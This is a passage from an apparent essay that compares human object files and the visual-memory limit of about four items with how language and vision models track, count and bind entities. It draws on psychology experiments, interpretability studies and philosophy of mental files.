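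Writing out the steps turns a question about the whole history into one about the latest line, which models answer much better. This may be why writing out the steps did not help in most of the comparisons in *Unable to Forget*, where the correct answer was already the latest value in the text.

Written steps have limits too. The Qwen model used roughly 230 to 250 tokens for each rearrangement on longer lists, and it got every step right in only one of four lists of 256. In another of Lee's tests, five people swapped rooms 1,000 times. Three of ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5, solved all five versions of the test by reasoning alone. Seven models also tried listing only the swaps while an ordinary program kept track of the rooms. All seven solved every version this way, including models that had solved none by reasoning alone.

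### Whether recomputation does the same job

One could conclude that a transformer has nothing like an object file, because models in the box task do not seem to keep a single lasting record for each box. Outdated values remain and compete with current ones, and a model can link a removal to a word instead of an individual object.

But the theory of object files is mainly about what the mind can do with an object, and a model that works out an object's current state from past changes can give the same answers as one that stores that state. If a key moves from box B to box C, and the model answers "C" when asked where the key is and "nothing" when asked what is in box B, it has access to the key's current state. Human object files can also keep old contents. In the preview experiment, people named a letter faster because the file still held it after it had left the screen.

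The two methods should perform differently in difficult cases, because recomputing takes more work as the number of changes that still matter grows, whereas a stored state needs only one revision per change. Consistent with this, models handle long series of overwritten values but fail on long series of swaps. Under a standard conjecture about computational complexity, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision cannot track rearrangements of five items over lists of every length unless it writes out intermediate steps. People would presumably also lose track of a long series of swaps, so failure on such a list does not by itself show that a system lacks object files.

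Recomputation therefore seems to be a good substitute for an object file when an entity has its own name and the answer depends on one or two changes. It works less well for following an individual, as the two pills show, because a model that searches by name needs something else to distinguish entities with the same name. The closest thing to an object file in these experiments is a line that the model writes for itself, such as "the pill in box 3 is still there". The model can use this line at later tokens and replace it with a newer one, but only if it has already worked out which pill was removed.

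## The limit of about four objects, in people and in networks

A model can write notes about as many objects as it has room for, but people relying on a glance or on memory usually manage about four. This limit appears in several quite different tasks, and some psychologists attribute it to a small pool of indexes or object files. Some networks also start to fail at about four or five objects, which could suggest a similar pool, though very different mechanisms can produce the same limit.

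### Four objects at a glance

Luck and Vogel (1997), in *The Capacity of Visual Working Memory for Features and Conjunctions*, showed people coloured squares for a tenth of a second. After a blank screen lasting just under a second, the squares returned, sometimes with one colour changed, and people said whether they saw a difference. They were almost perfect with up to three squares and did steadily worse as the number rose from four to twelve.

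Luck and Vogel then used bars that varied in colour, orientation, size and whether they had a gap. People did about as well when any of the four features could change as when only one could. Four bars have 16 features, so the limit seemed to apply to objects rather than to individual features. This would fit with people keeping about four object files, each holding several features. The evidence is weaker when the features are of the same kind. Luck and Vogel reported that people remembered two-coloured squares as well as plain ones, but Wheeler and Treisman (2002) found that performance depended on the number of colours.

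People can also say almost instantly how many things they see if there are no more than about four, an ability called subitizing. Each extra item adds roughly 40 to 100 milliseconds to the response time within this range, and about 300 milliseconds beyond it. Trick and Pylyshyn (1994) proposed that every item in a small group gets an index, so a person only has to register how many indexes are in use. If so, subitizing should fail when early vision cannot separate the items from their surroundings. People can indeed subitize Os among Xs, but not Os among Qs, where they have to inspect each letter.

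Infants seem to have a limit of about three objects. Feigenson, Carey and Hauser (2002) let 10- and 12-month-olds watch an experimenter put crackers one at a time into two containers, then choose a container. The infants chose two crackers over one and three over two, but chose at random between two and four. They apparently kept a record of each cracker and lost track when one container held more than three. The 1:2 ratio cannot explain the failure, because six-month-olds can tell 8 dots from 16.

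Cowan's review, *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001), brought together many such findings. George Miller's more famous estimate, from 1956, was seven. Cowan argued that people reach seven only by rehearsing items or by grouping them into familiar units, such as remembering the letters F, B and I as one unit. In tasks that prevent both, most adults remember three to five units.

Two tasks can both have a limit of about four objects without sharing the same capacity. If tracking objects and remembering colours used the same four indexes, doing both at once should be as hard as doing two tracking tasks or two memory tasks at once. Fougnie and Marois (2006) found that tracking and memory interfered with each other, but less than two tasks of the same kind did, so they must have partly separate limits.

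### Estimating the number

Someone who remembers nothing about a display will still give some correct answers by guessing. Cowan's formula corrects for this. Suppose a display has $N$ items, one of them returns, and the person has to say whether it has changed. If they remember $K$ of the items, they know the answer with probability $K/N$. Otherwise they guess "changed" with some probability $g$. The hit rate $H$ (how often they report a real change) and the false-alarm rate $F$ (how often they report a change that did not happen) are then

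$$H = \frac{K}{N} + \left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right)g, \qquad F = \left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right)g$$

Subtracting the second from the first removes the guesses:

$$K = N(H-F)$$

With six items, 80% hits and 15% false alarms, $K$ is 6 × (0.80 − 0.15), or 3.9. The estimate cannot exceed the number of items shown, so a test with four items cannot measure a capacity above four.

The right formula also depends on the design of the test. If the test shows the whole display again, someone who remembers four unchanged items still cannot rule out a change in the other two. Pashler's earlier formula allows for this by dividing by $1-F$, which gives an estimate of 4.6 from the same scores.

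Both formulas assume that people remember an item completely or not at all. If memories instead vary in quality, the formula still produces a number, which can look like a fixed capacity. Suppose a person remembers something about every item, but less clearly as the number of items grows. Psychologists measure this clarity with $d'$, the average difference between the evidence on "changed" and "unchanged" trials, in units of its random variation. A $d'$ of 0 is chance. If $d'$ is 10 divided by the number of items, and the person favours neither answer, Cowan's formula gives these results:

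| Items shown | $d'$ | $H-F$ | Estimated $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 0.99 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.79 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 0.47 | 3.7 |
| 12 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 3.9 |

The estimate levels off just below four, even though this imaginary person stores every item. The value of 10 is arbitrary, and a larger one would raise the plateau. A plateau in $K$ is therefore weak evidence for a store with four places.

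### Slots or a shared resource

Psychologists have argued for decades about how human memory is limited. On the slot view, memory has a fixed number of slots, and an item that does not get one is not stored at all. On the resource view, people divide a limited resource among all the items, so they remember each item less precisely as the number of items grows.

Researchers test these views by asking people to reproduce a colour from memory on a colour wheel, which shows the size of each error. Zhang and Luck (2008) found that beyond about three items, random guesses appeared to become more common while the precision of the remaining memories stayed constant, as the slot view predicts. Bays and Husain (2008) tested memory for location and orientation and found that precision fell even between one item and two, well below any limit of four. When one item stood out, people remembered it more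 precisely and the others less precisely, which is hard to explain if every slot is the same.

Estimated capacity also depends on the kind of object. Alvarez and Cavanagh (2004) estimated a capacity of 4.4 for plain colours but only 1.6 for shaded cubes. Defenders of slots reply that people may store four cubes but fail to notice a change because the cubes look so alike. Awh, Barton and Vogel (2007) supported this by showing that people detected changes from a cube to a quite different kind of object about as well as they detected changes of colour.

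The argument also applies to tracking, where Pylyshyn and Storm's results fitted a limit of at least four targets. Alvarez and Franconeri (2007) found that people could track up to eight objects when the objects moved slowly enough, but only one when they moved very fast. A fixed pool of four or five indexes does not explain how people track eight, unless they switch between the objects, which could work because slow objects stay near their last known positions. A flexible resource explains the result more simply, because faster objects would each need a larger share.

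Franconeri, Jonathan and Scimeca (2010) proposed that the real constraint is spacing. Fast objects pass close to one another more often, and more targets mean more such encounters. When the researchers kept the distances between objects the same, large changes in speed made no difference. They concluded that people could track any number of objects if the objects stayed far enough apart. Later experiments by Holcombe and colleagues cast doubt on this. Adding a second target lowered the fastest speed people could follow, even when the targets were widely separated. Spacing clearly matters, but it is probably not the only limit. Alvarez and Cavanagh (2005) found that people could track almost twice as many targets when the targets were split evenly between the left and right sides of the centre of gaze, as if each half of the brain had its own tracking capacity.

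A recent proposal, *Contextual Pointers and Sensory Codes in Working Memory*, combines both views. It divides working memory into a small number of separate pointers, which keep items distinct by place and time, and a store of sensory detail that can be more or less precise. A pointer restores the detail when a person needs it. This division resembles the one between indexes and object files. Under the proposal, the number of items would have a firm limit even if the precision of each memory varied, which fits both the brain signals that change with the number of items and the errors on the colour wheel. So far it is a framework with predictions to test, and it would still have to explain how people track eight slow objects.

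### Vision-language models in 2024

In 2024, vision-language models appeared to have about the same limit as people. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested four leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models counted up to five objects very accurately but did much worse with six or more. Models that generate pictures also became unreliable when asked to draw more than about five animals or pieces of food.

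The number of objects was only part of the cause. The models always detected a green circle among red circles, even with 50 of them. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, as in Treisman's experiments, their accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell steeply as the researchers added more.

The researchers had the models describe scenes of 8 to 15 objects and counted what they call feature triplets. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, because one pair shares a colour and another pair shares a shape. Such a set could lead a model to report a yellow X. Descriptions contained more errors when scenes had more triplets or more objects.

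These two causes are closely linked because the number of possible triplets grows much faster than the number of objects. Five objects contain 10 triplets, ten contain 120, and fifteen contain 455. If each triplet has some chance of causing a mistake, accuracy can fall sharply after five or six objects without any pool running out.

Campbell and colleagues attribute these errors to overlap between the representations of objects that share a feature. Haputhanthri and colleagues later measured this overlap inside Qwen2.5-VL. Some of the same researchers have suggested that human capacity limits arise in the same way, as a drawback of building representations from reusable parts.

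The explanation fits the counting results less well. Models counted best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. The errors with identical objects are failures to individuate them. They cannot come from pairing a colour with the wrong shape, because swapping features between identical objects changes nothing. The instructions may also have contributed, since they told the models to describe every object before giving a total. A model can easily check whether its list already includes a purple star, but not whether it includes the fourth of nine red circles.

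### Current models

The apparent match with people has since disappeared. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, asked nine newer models to count black dots. They estimated the largest number of dots up to which each model's exact answers stayed at least 80% correct:

| Model | Counting range | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 3–20 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 6–7 |
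| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 6–15 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 6–9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 4–9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 3–12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 6–50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 50–200 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 100–200 |

Some of these models did hidden reasoning before answering, so the test is not equivalent to showing a person the dots for a moment. People also have no limit of four when they can count the dots one by one. The models did much worse on photographs than on dots. When a photograph contained 8 to 80 objects, the two strongest Gemini models were right about half the time and the others were right between 11% and 25% of the time.

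The researchers also let the models point at objects by placing numbered tags anywhere in the image. A model could look at the result and add more tags. If the models failed only because they could not mark which objects they had counted, this should have helped all of them. On the dots, it raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 36% to 50% but lowered GPT-5 mini's from 48% to 18%. Across dots and photographs, GPT-5 mini left about 79% of the objects untagged. Grok 4.5 often gave a total that differed from the number of tags it had placed. The models therefore seem to fail for several reasons, including placing tags inaccurately and not using the tags they placed.

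### Seventy to 132 objects

A much larger number comes from Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*. They tested Gemini 3.7 Flash on rows and grids of digits written as text. The model had to report how many cells contained a certain digit, sometimes after applying a rule in its head, such as changing every 5 to a 3. Neighbouring cells with the same digit count as one object, so the row "3 3 0 3" contains two objects made of 3s. The researchers found the largest answer the model could usually get exactly right and estimated how many objects it had to handle at that point:

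| Task | Cells | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Count cells in a row | 326 | 132 |
| Lengthen each run in a row, then count | 282 | 70 |
| Recolour cells in a row, then count | 253 | 103 |
| Delete single cells in a row, then count | 238 | 82 |
| Recolour regions in a grid, then count | 340 | 85 |
| Delete single cells in a grid, then count | 334 | 72 |

Moving the recolouring task from a row to a grid let the model count a third more cells but did not increase the number of objects. This somewhat supports the idea that the model's limit depends on objects. However, the number of objects varied almost twofold between tasks, and the experiment did not separate the difficulty of handling more objects from that of handling larger ones or applying the rule.

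These figures are not comparable with the human limit of about four objects. The model reasoned before it answered and needed only a total, so it never had to keep 132 objects available at once and report something about any of them.

A model's limit also changes with the material. Gemini 3.7 Flash counted up to about 150 dots in an image, but up to about 350 copies of the letter "a" in a text. Claude Sonnet 5 counted up to 89 letters when they were separated by commas, but only 19 when they were separated by section signs. The separator would hardly matter if the model simply ran out of places for objects.

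Dai and Fan also looked inside six open models. When a sequence was too long for a model to count, its early layers still contained a signal that usually rose with the true number but was no longer exact. By the last layer, the signal fell as the true number rose. Some information about the total was therefore present in the early layers but did not reach the answer.

### How many pairs a model can recall

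A recall test comes closer to measuring how many objects a network can keep distinct. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tested models by giving them a list that paired each entity with a one-word task, then asking for one entity's task. The paper defined the threshold as the number of pairs at which recall fell below the midpoint between chance and the model's score with a single pair. If a model is right 96% of the time with one pair and chance is 4%, the midpoint is 50%.

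Among 29 open models with up to 12 billion parameters, the threshold ranged from 3 to 24. The true range is wider, because the test stopped at 24 and three models reached it. Models from before 2023 had a median of 3, compared with 16 for newer ones.

Size had different effects in different families. In the older Pythia family, the threshold stayed between 3 and 6 as the models grew from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In the newer Qwen2.5 family it rose from 3 to 10 to 24 between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, then fell to 16 at 7 billion. A finer test on models of up to 3 billion parameters found that capacity grew with the number of parameters $P$:

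$$K_{50} = c\,P^{0.82}$$

Here $K_{50}$ is the number of pairs at which recall reaches the midpoint, and $c$ is a constant. Doubling a model's size would raise its capacity by a factor of about 1.8. The formula is based on only 11 models from four families and does not fit them closely. The two tests also gave different thresholds for some models, such as OPT-1.3B, which had a threshold of 10 in one and 38 in the other.

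Poor recall does not show that the model failed to store the pairs. Ravulapalli and Chadha write the chance of a correct answer as

$$p = b + (1-b)\,s\,a$$

where $b$ is the chance of guessing correctly, $s$ is the chance that the model has kept the pair, and $a$ is the chance that it can reach a pair it has kept. If a model keeps half the pairs and can reach them all, it scores 52% when $b$ is 4%. If it keeps them all and can reach only half, it also scores 52%.

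Some of the loss in these models probably occurs at retrieval. When the researchers put 256 tokens of unrelated text between a list of eight pairs and the question, median recall across eight models fell from 54% to 20%. An entity's place in the list predicted errors better than the overlap between the entities' vectors did. Gur-Arieh's team also found that retrieval by position becomes unreliable in long lists.

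### Finding an item and misreading it

In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) tried to separate failures to find an item from failures to use it. The experiments used the N-back task, in which people or models read a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter $N$ places earlier. In the 2-back version, the last letter of "T, K, T" is a match, but the last letter of "T, K, M, T" is not, because the earlier T is three places back. Psychologists call this kind of misleading repetition a lure.

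In $N$-back tasks, people do worse as $N$ grows and often mistake lures for matches. Gong found the same pattern in 15 language models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Their median $d'$ fell from 2.57 at $N = 1$ to 0.91 at $N = 4$. In the 2-back task, they typically accepted 79% of lures that were one place off, but only 4% of other non-matching letters. The models cannot have run out of storage, because every letter was still in the text and available to attention.

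When the models missed a real match, the attention heads most important for the task were usually attending to the right letter. They attended elsewhere in only 7% to 16% of misses, depending on $N$. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that attention is too imprecise and partly falls on the target's neighbours.

Lures caused a different kind of error. When a model accepted one, its heads had nearly always attended more to a neighbour of the target, typically the lure, than to the target itself. The heads apparently attended to a matching letter regardless of its position, instead of attending to the target position so that the letter there could be compared. The model could still have used information about the lure's position to reject it. In the 2-back task, a probe could read that information from the model's activations almost perfectly, including on most of the trials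 the model got wrong, but the model's answers hardly reflected it.

Gong then compared two ways of improving performance. Sharpening the attention of the three most important heads raised $d'$ by a median of only 0.05. Partly erasing the identity of every earlier letter except the target raised it by 0.60, and helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and $N$. Erasing random information of the same size had no effect. With the other letters suppressed, the largest model did better on 3-back than it normally did on 2-back. These results are strong evidence that the other letters interfere with the decision. The researcher has to know in advance which letter is the target, so the erasure is not a practical remedy.

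These models are small by current standards, and the experiments used only one task. The transformer architecture also doesn't make the decline inevitable, since a two-layer transformer trained from scratch on the N-back task did about equally well for every $N$ from 1 to 6.

Some psychologists similarly think that people still have the items in working memory but confuse them when they have to use one. Behaviour alone rarely shows whether a person retrieved the wrong item or misused the right one, so it is useful to be able to observe both steps in a network.

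### Why a score near four is weak evidence

The Pythia models with 1.4, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters all have a threshold of 4, but the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters reached 24 on the same test, so four is not a general property of transformers that bind names to attributes. The Pythia result also does not show that those models have about four indexes, because the test can be done without an index. Each entity has its own name, so a model can find the right pair by name and fail as the pairs begin to interfere.

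The number also depends on how much accuracy the researcher demands. Ravulapalli and Chadha fit each model's decline with a smooth curve. If a model must keep a proportion $q$ of its single-pair performance above chance, the curve allows

$$K_q = K_{50}\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

pairs, where $\beta$ is the steepness of the decline. Take a model with a midpoint of 16 and a steepness of 1.5, which is within the range they measured. If the researcher requires 90% instead of 50%, its capacity falls from 16 to 3.7. Nothing about the model has changed. Studies of people also use different criteria, so two reports of "about four" may not describe the same level of performance.

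A figure near four can come from something other than memory. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained tiny transformers of about 5 million parameters directly on the recall task and calculated a capacity of 3.7 pairs from how often training succeeded with lists of different lengths. That figure describes what such a network can readily learn, not how many places it has for objects.

Better evidence for an index would come from intervening in the mechanism. Assouel and colleagues did this when they changed a position ID and the model reported a different object's features. That result would be equally convincing whether the model could handle three objects or three hundred. To use capacity as evidence, researchers would need to test more specific predictions. If the model has a fixed pool of indexes, adding features to each object should barely affect performance, but adding one object too many should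 leave some object without an index. If interference causes the limit, similar objects should impair performance more than different ones, however many there are. The vision-language models of 2024 fitted the interference pattern.

### Sharing a role without sharing a limit

Networks could have something like indexes even without a fixed limit. The theory of visual indexes includes a pool of four or five, but an index can individuate an object, follow it and give access to its features however many indexes there are. If people turned out to track eight slow objects with eight indexes, Pylyshyn would have to revise his estimate of the pool's size but could keep his account of what an index does.

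Slot Attention illustrates the same point, since the slots that Locatello's team added after training served the same function as the original ones. A fixed limit on the number of slots doesn't make them indexes either, because the network still uses stored features to match slots to objects.

The human limit may come more from the brain than from the task of keeping objects apart. Objects close together in a scene activate overlapping groups of visual neurons, which could explain why spacing matters so much in tracking. A language model gives every token its own vector, so adding an entity to a text does not take a vector away from another entity. The model has difficulty later, when it has to pick out one of many similar records.

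Language models lack a small pool of indexes, which makes their binding vectors less like visual indexes. In Pylyshyn's theory, a person has only a few indexes, so they also select which objects the person can examine further. A language model can mark every entity in a list, whether or not the question will concern it, and selects one only when it retrieves an answer. So a binding vector can help give access to an entity's features without doing the selecting that a visual index does.

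## What makes an object representation unified

A network can pick out an object and give access to its features without sharing the human limit of about four. One could use this similarity to argue for a bolder conclusion:

1. Object files are unified representations of objects.
2. Some representations in neural networks play the same role as object files.
3. So some neural networks have unified representations of objects.

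As it stands, the conclusion does not follow, because two things can play the same role and differ in other ways. A map and a list of directions can both get a driver to the station, but only the map shows what lies on either side of the route. The argument also has to assume that being unified is part of an object file's role, not just a fact about how the brain performs it. Whether that assumption is plausible depends on what "unified" means.

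### Three meanings of "unified"

A hospital could unify its records on a patient in several ways. It could keep every document in one folder. It could keep X-rays in one department and blood results in another, and write the same patient number on both. Or it could let a doctor who opens one result see all the others, and make sure that any correction reaches everyone who uses them. The same distinctions apply to a representation of an object:

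- **Shared storage:** the system keeps the object's features in one place.
- **Shared index:** the same marker links the features, wherever the system keeps them.
- **Joint use:** the system can get from one feature to the others, and can revise what it will retrieve about the object when the object changes.

A patient's documents can be stored together without being usable together, as when they are in a folder that nobody can open. Using the documents together also doesn't require a patient number, since a clerk could find them all by the patient's name and date of birth.

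Psychologists sometimes call object files "unified" in another sense, meaning that different tasks and effects all reveal the same kind of representation. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Best Game in Town*, report that this is the standard view of tracking tasks, memory tasks, the preview benefit and infants' expectations about hidden objects. Even if there is only one kind of representation, an object's features could still be stored in many places.

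Block (2023) argues in *Let's Get Rid of the Concept of an Object File* that object files are not a single kind of representation. He points out that the brief forms of visual memory closest to perception hold two or three times as much as working memory, and that working memory reshapes its contents to suit the task. In one experiment he cites, people remembered either the tilt of a striped pattern or the direction of a cloud of moving dots, and brain scans suggested that they stored each as a single tilted stripe. If Block is right, the claim that object files are unified is about two kinds of representation, one perceptual and one in working memory.

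### How far object files are unified

The main theories agree that something links, or indexes, the features of one object, and that people can use this link to retrieve and update them. They differ on how the features are stored. Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs describe a file that collects an object's features, which suggests that they are stored together. Green and Quilty-Dunn divide the file into separate slots for different kinds of feature. Pylyshyn's index stores nothing, so the features linked to it could be stored anywhere.

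Fougnie, Cormiea and Alvarez (2012), in *Object-based benefits without object-based representations*, tested whether people store the features of an object as a single unit. Twenty-one people tried to remember five colours and five orientations. In one condition, five coloured triangles had both kinds of feature. In the other, five circles had the colours and five black triangles had the orientations. After a delay of 0.9 seconds, people reproduced one colour and one orientation. The researchers used the size of the errors to estimate how often people had remembered a feature and how often they had guessed:

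| Feature remembered | Five objects | Ten objects |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 62.0% | 33.0% |
| Orientation | 47.2% | 23.0% |

People remembered about twice as many features when those features belonged to half as many objects. This looks like evidence for shared storage. But if people stored each triangle as a unit, anyone who forgot its orientation should also have forgotten its colour. In fact, they still remembered the colour 52% of the time. The dependence between the two features can be written as

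$$I = 1 - \frac{P(\text{colour remembered} \mid \text{orientation forgotten})}{P(\text{colour remembered})}$$

$I$ is 1 if people always lose both features together and 0 if they lose them independently. These figures give about 0.16 for colour, and the same calculation gives about 0.30 for orientation. The researchers calculated an average of 22.8%. People remembered 54.6% of the features of the five objects, so the results are consistent with at most about 0.6 fully integrated objects (0.546 × 0.228 × 5).

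Five objects is slightly more than most people can remember, so the researchers repeated the experiment with four and found nearly the same dependence (23.1%). They also considered whether reporting one feature made people forget the other, which would make the features look more independent than they were. But people guessed slightly less often in their second report (54%) than in their first (57%).

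Fougnie and colleagues suggest that separate, noisy groups of neurons maintain colour and orientation, while a process that refreshes memories works on whole objects. With fewer objects to refresh, every feature would be more likely to survive, but each could still be lost on its own. The experiment did not record brain activity, so this is a proposal, but it fits other evidence that the brain codes colour and orientation independently. Features that people perceive together, such as height and width, may also be lost together.

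Quilty-Dunn and colleagues describe similar findings with everyday objects. People can remember whether a book was open but forget its colour, or attribute a feature of one object to another. Infants sometimes keep track of a hidden object after forgetting all the features they had stored about it. These results count against shared storage but fit a shared index, because a person can forget or misattribute a feature while still representing the object.

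Good evidence also supports joint use in people, but not an all-or-nothing version of it. When a shape splits in two, people seem to discard their memory of the whole shape and start again, but in other tasks they can change one feature and keep the rest. Object files therefore seem to be unified by a shared index and, to a large extent, by joint use.

### How alike two mechanisms must be

Philosophers have a related debate about mental files, which are supposed to organise a person's thoughts about particular things. In an example from Goodman and Gray, in *Mental Filing*, someone follows a bird across the sky, notices its yellow bill and then its graduated tail, and concludes that it is a yellow-billed cuckoo. This conclusion depends on treating the bill and the tail as belonging to the same bird:

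$$F(a),\; G(a) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists x\,(F(x) \land G(x))$$

Here $a$ is the bird, $F$ means "has a yellow bill" and $G$ means "has a graduated tail". The conclusion is that something has both.

If the person had instead stored two observations, of bird $a$ and bird $b$, along with a belief that $a$ is $b$, the problem would remain, as Goodman (2024) explains in *Mental Files*. The person would still have to take the $a$ in that belief to be the same bird as the $a$ in the first observation, and adding another belief to connect them would raise the same problem. At some point the mind has to treat two thoughts as being about one thing without a separate thought that they are.

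Clarke (2022), in *Mental Filing Systems*, argues that whatever causes people to make such inferences is a mental file if it has the right structure. That structure consists of something that works like a folder, a changeable collection of descriptions, and an association that makes the person treat the descriptions as being about one thing. It does not matter what the parts are made of, just as a cardboard folder and a computer directory can both be files. Clarke thinks the alternatives are worse because they require denying either that people make these inferences or that anything in the mind causes them to.

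Goodman and Gray think the folder is unnecessary because links between individual thoughts could serve the same purpose, a view they describe as mental filing without mental files. Tałasiewicz (2022) defends the folder against them in *Files are mental particulars*. Everyone in this debate can accept the inference about the cuckoo, so they disagree about inner organisation rather than about what people can do.

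These philosophers write about human thought, and Goodman and Gray explicitly set aside the object files of visual psychology. But the same choice arises for networks. A set of matching marks in a transformer might be enough to play the role of an object file if that role requires only the right links, but may not be if it requires a folder.

Under a very loose standard, even a simple program that searches a text for "Ann" and joins everything it finds would have a unified representation of her. The program would give the right answers about Ann in most texts, but it would merge two people with the same name. A very strict standard, such as one that requires biological neurons or errors at exactly the same number of objects as humans, would exclude neural networks almost by definition.

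A better standard is to compare what two mechanisms do in a wide range of cases, including difficult ones. A sundial and a watch both tell the time at noon, but only the watch works at night, which is predictable from how each is built. The mechanisms being compared need not have the same internal organisation, but knowing how each is organised helps predict where it will fail.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues propose a more specific test, in which the parts of a representation must stay the same when combined differently. They argue that object files pass, since people can misattribute an intact feature to another object. They also argue that networks fail if they bind two vectors by multiplying every number in one by every number in the other, because the result does not contain the original vectors.

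Binding vectors in language models do better on this test, because the model adds the mark to the attribute's vector and the two remain separate terms. Entity slots do worse, because the directions for "calm" in the current-entity slot are almost unrelated to those in the prior-entity slot, so the model represents the trait differently depending on the role of the person who has it. The same model could therefore pass the test with one mechanism and fail it with another.

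### Marked alike but stored apart

When a text states that Alice lives in the capital of France, a language model can put matching binding vectors on "Alice" and "France". These vectors share an index but are stored at different tokens. One could object that they are two representations with matching labels, and that nothing represents Alice together with her country.

The best reply is that the brain also seems to store an object's features separately. If separate groups of neurons maintain a triangle's colour and orientation, a rule that excludes the language model for storing features separately would exclude people too. This reply depends only on the finding that people can lose one feature and keep another, so it works even if Scholte and de Haan are right to reject the idea that the visual cortex has a separate module for each feature.

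A critic could answer that people also have a process that refreshes the whole object while they remember it. The language model doesn't bring Alice and France together until a question or a later word makes the connection useful. This difference is real, but it concerns when the system uses the link. The link can exist before then, just as a hospital's records can share a patient number when nobody is reading them.

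It is less clear that the mark belongs to Alice. Each person in the main experiments had only one attribute, so the mark did not have to link several features of one individual. In texts that give several facts about each entity, Dai and colleagues found a separate direction for the entity's number, which all its attributes could share, as a unified representation would require.

Zhou's results suggest instead that models number each fact. If so, "Ann lives in Rome" and "Ann plays the violin" would have different marks, and only her name would connect Rome with the violin. The matching marks would unify each fact, but not everything the text states about Ann. A text about two people called Ann would be a good test, because the model could not use the name to keep their attributes separate.

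### Readable but unused

In the list "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the tokens of Bob's sentence also hold Alice's name and height in the prior-entity slot. This is closer to shared storage than a pair of binding vectors is, because the name and height are in one short stretch of text, often at a single token.

Bogdan and Lindsey tested whether the model uses them together. In one list, Alice was tall and Carol was funny. In another, Alice was funny and Carol was tall. Bob always came after Alice, and David after Carol. They copied the activations for Bob's and David's sentences from the second list into the first, so that the prior-entity slot now described Carol as tall. This had no effect when the model had to name the tall character, but copying the activations for Alice's and Carol's own sentences changed the answer.

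The model seems to store the information together without using it together. Someone defending the slot as a unified representation could reply that the model does use it for other questions, such as who comes after Alice and whether two neighbours have opposite traits. Similarly, most people would still call a doctor's notes a record of a patient even if the billing department never read them.

But finding the next person requires only Alice's name, and checking for a conflict requires only her trait. Neither task shows that the model can use her name to retrieve her trait within the slot. Joint use would require this, and the test that required it showed no effect.

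Revision is also a problem for the slot, because the copy at Bob's tokens would stay the same if a later sentence corrected Alice's height. Finding "tall" there with a probe would then not show that the model still treats Alice as tall.

The result counts against treating everything a probe can read about an object as part of one representation. The model may still have a unified representation of Alice, because her own tokens did affect the answer. That effect is better evidence for a unified representation, although each person in these lists had only a name and a trait.

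### An index with limited reach

Attention addresses come close to a shared index in vision transformers, because different parts of one person direct their attention to a similar region. In *Objects as Addresses*, replacing the spatial request in one patch's query redirected its attention from person A to person B. The researchers also made this change in steps:

| Size of the change | Attention on B minus A |
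|---|---|
| None | −.50 |
| One half | −.21 |
| Three quarters | +.03 |
| Full | +.22 |
| One and a half times | +.42 |

Attention moved gradually from person A to person B as the query changed. When the researchers took the new query from a different patch on person A, the edited patch still attended mostly to A (−.41). Within this head, the query works much like an index to a particular person.

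Later heads still favoured person A after the full change, and in one of them the difference barely moved (from −.28 to −.24). This could mean that the network has no shared index, which in Pylyshyn's theory gives later processes access to the same object. If each head works out its own address, the network may instead have many temporary pointers that usually agree because they all depend on the same image.

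The strongest reply is that the edit changed only one patch at one head. If one page of a hospital record had the wrong patient number, staff could still identify the patient from the other pages, but that would not show that the number is useless.

The experiment establishes an index for one head but not for the network as a whole. To test for a shared index, the researchers could change every patch on person A and check whether the change carries over to heads they had not edited. If they had to edit each head separately, the network would have many indexes rather than one.

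### Object files and conscious perception

Requiring an index to guide every later process may be too strict even for people. In *The Relationship Between Object Files and Conscious Perception*, Mitroff, Scholl and Wynn (2005) showed people two identical objects that moved towards each other, met and moved apart. The display was ambiguous because the objects could have passed each other (streaming) or bounced back.

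The researchers asked people whether they saw the objects stream past each other or bounce. They also used the preview benefit to test how the visual system had linked the objects before and after they met. Suppose a letter appears on the left-hand object before the two meet. People should then recognise the letter faster on the right if the object streams past the other, and faster on the left if it bounces back.

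In displays designed to favour streaming, people reported seeing each object continue on its path in more than 95% of trials. Yet the preview benefit was strong in the opposite direction, as if the object files, and the information stored in them, had bounced.

The fact that later heads follow a different person is therefore a weaker reason to dismiss attention addresses. In people, too, the link that guides one response can conflict with the link that guides another, yet psychologists still describe the stored information as an object file. The comparison has limits, since the researchers warn that such displays are specialised and may not reflect ordinary vision. Conscious perception and object files may agree nearly all the time outside the laboratory. Even so, we cannot assume that an object file is a person's only representation of an object's history, or that it determines what the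 person sees.

A file may also hold contents that a person does not consciously perceive. Block reports that when he watches the displays used in preview experiments, he sees only empty boxes moving once the letters disappear. Other researchers have found the preview benefit after delays of up to eight seconds, so the visual system can keep a letter linked to a box for seconds after the person stops seeing it there. The memory may still be partly conscious, since a person may be able to recall the letter without seeing it.

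The preview benefit can differ from what people consciously see, so a similar result in a network would not show that the network sees anything. A unified representation of an object also would not make the network a unified subject or give it a unified experience, because linking an object's features is different from having a single point of view to which all experiences belong.
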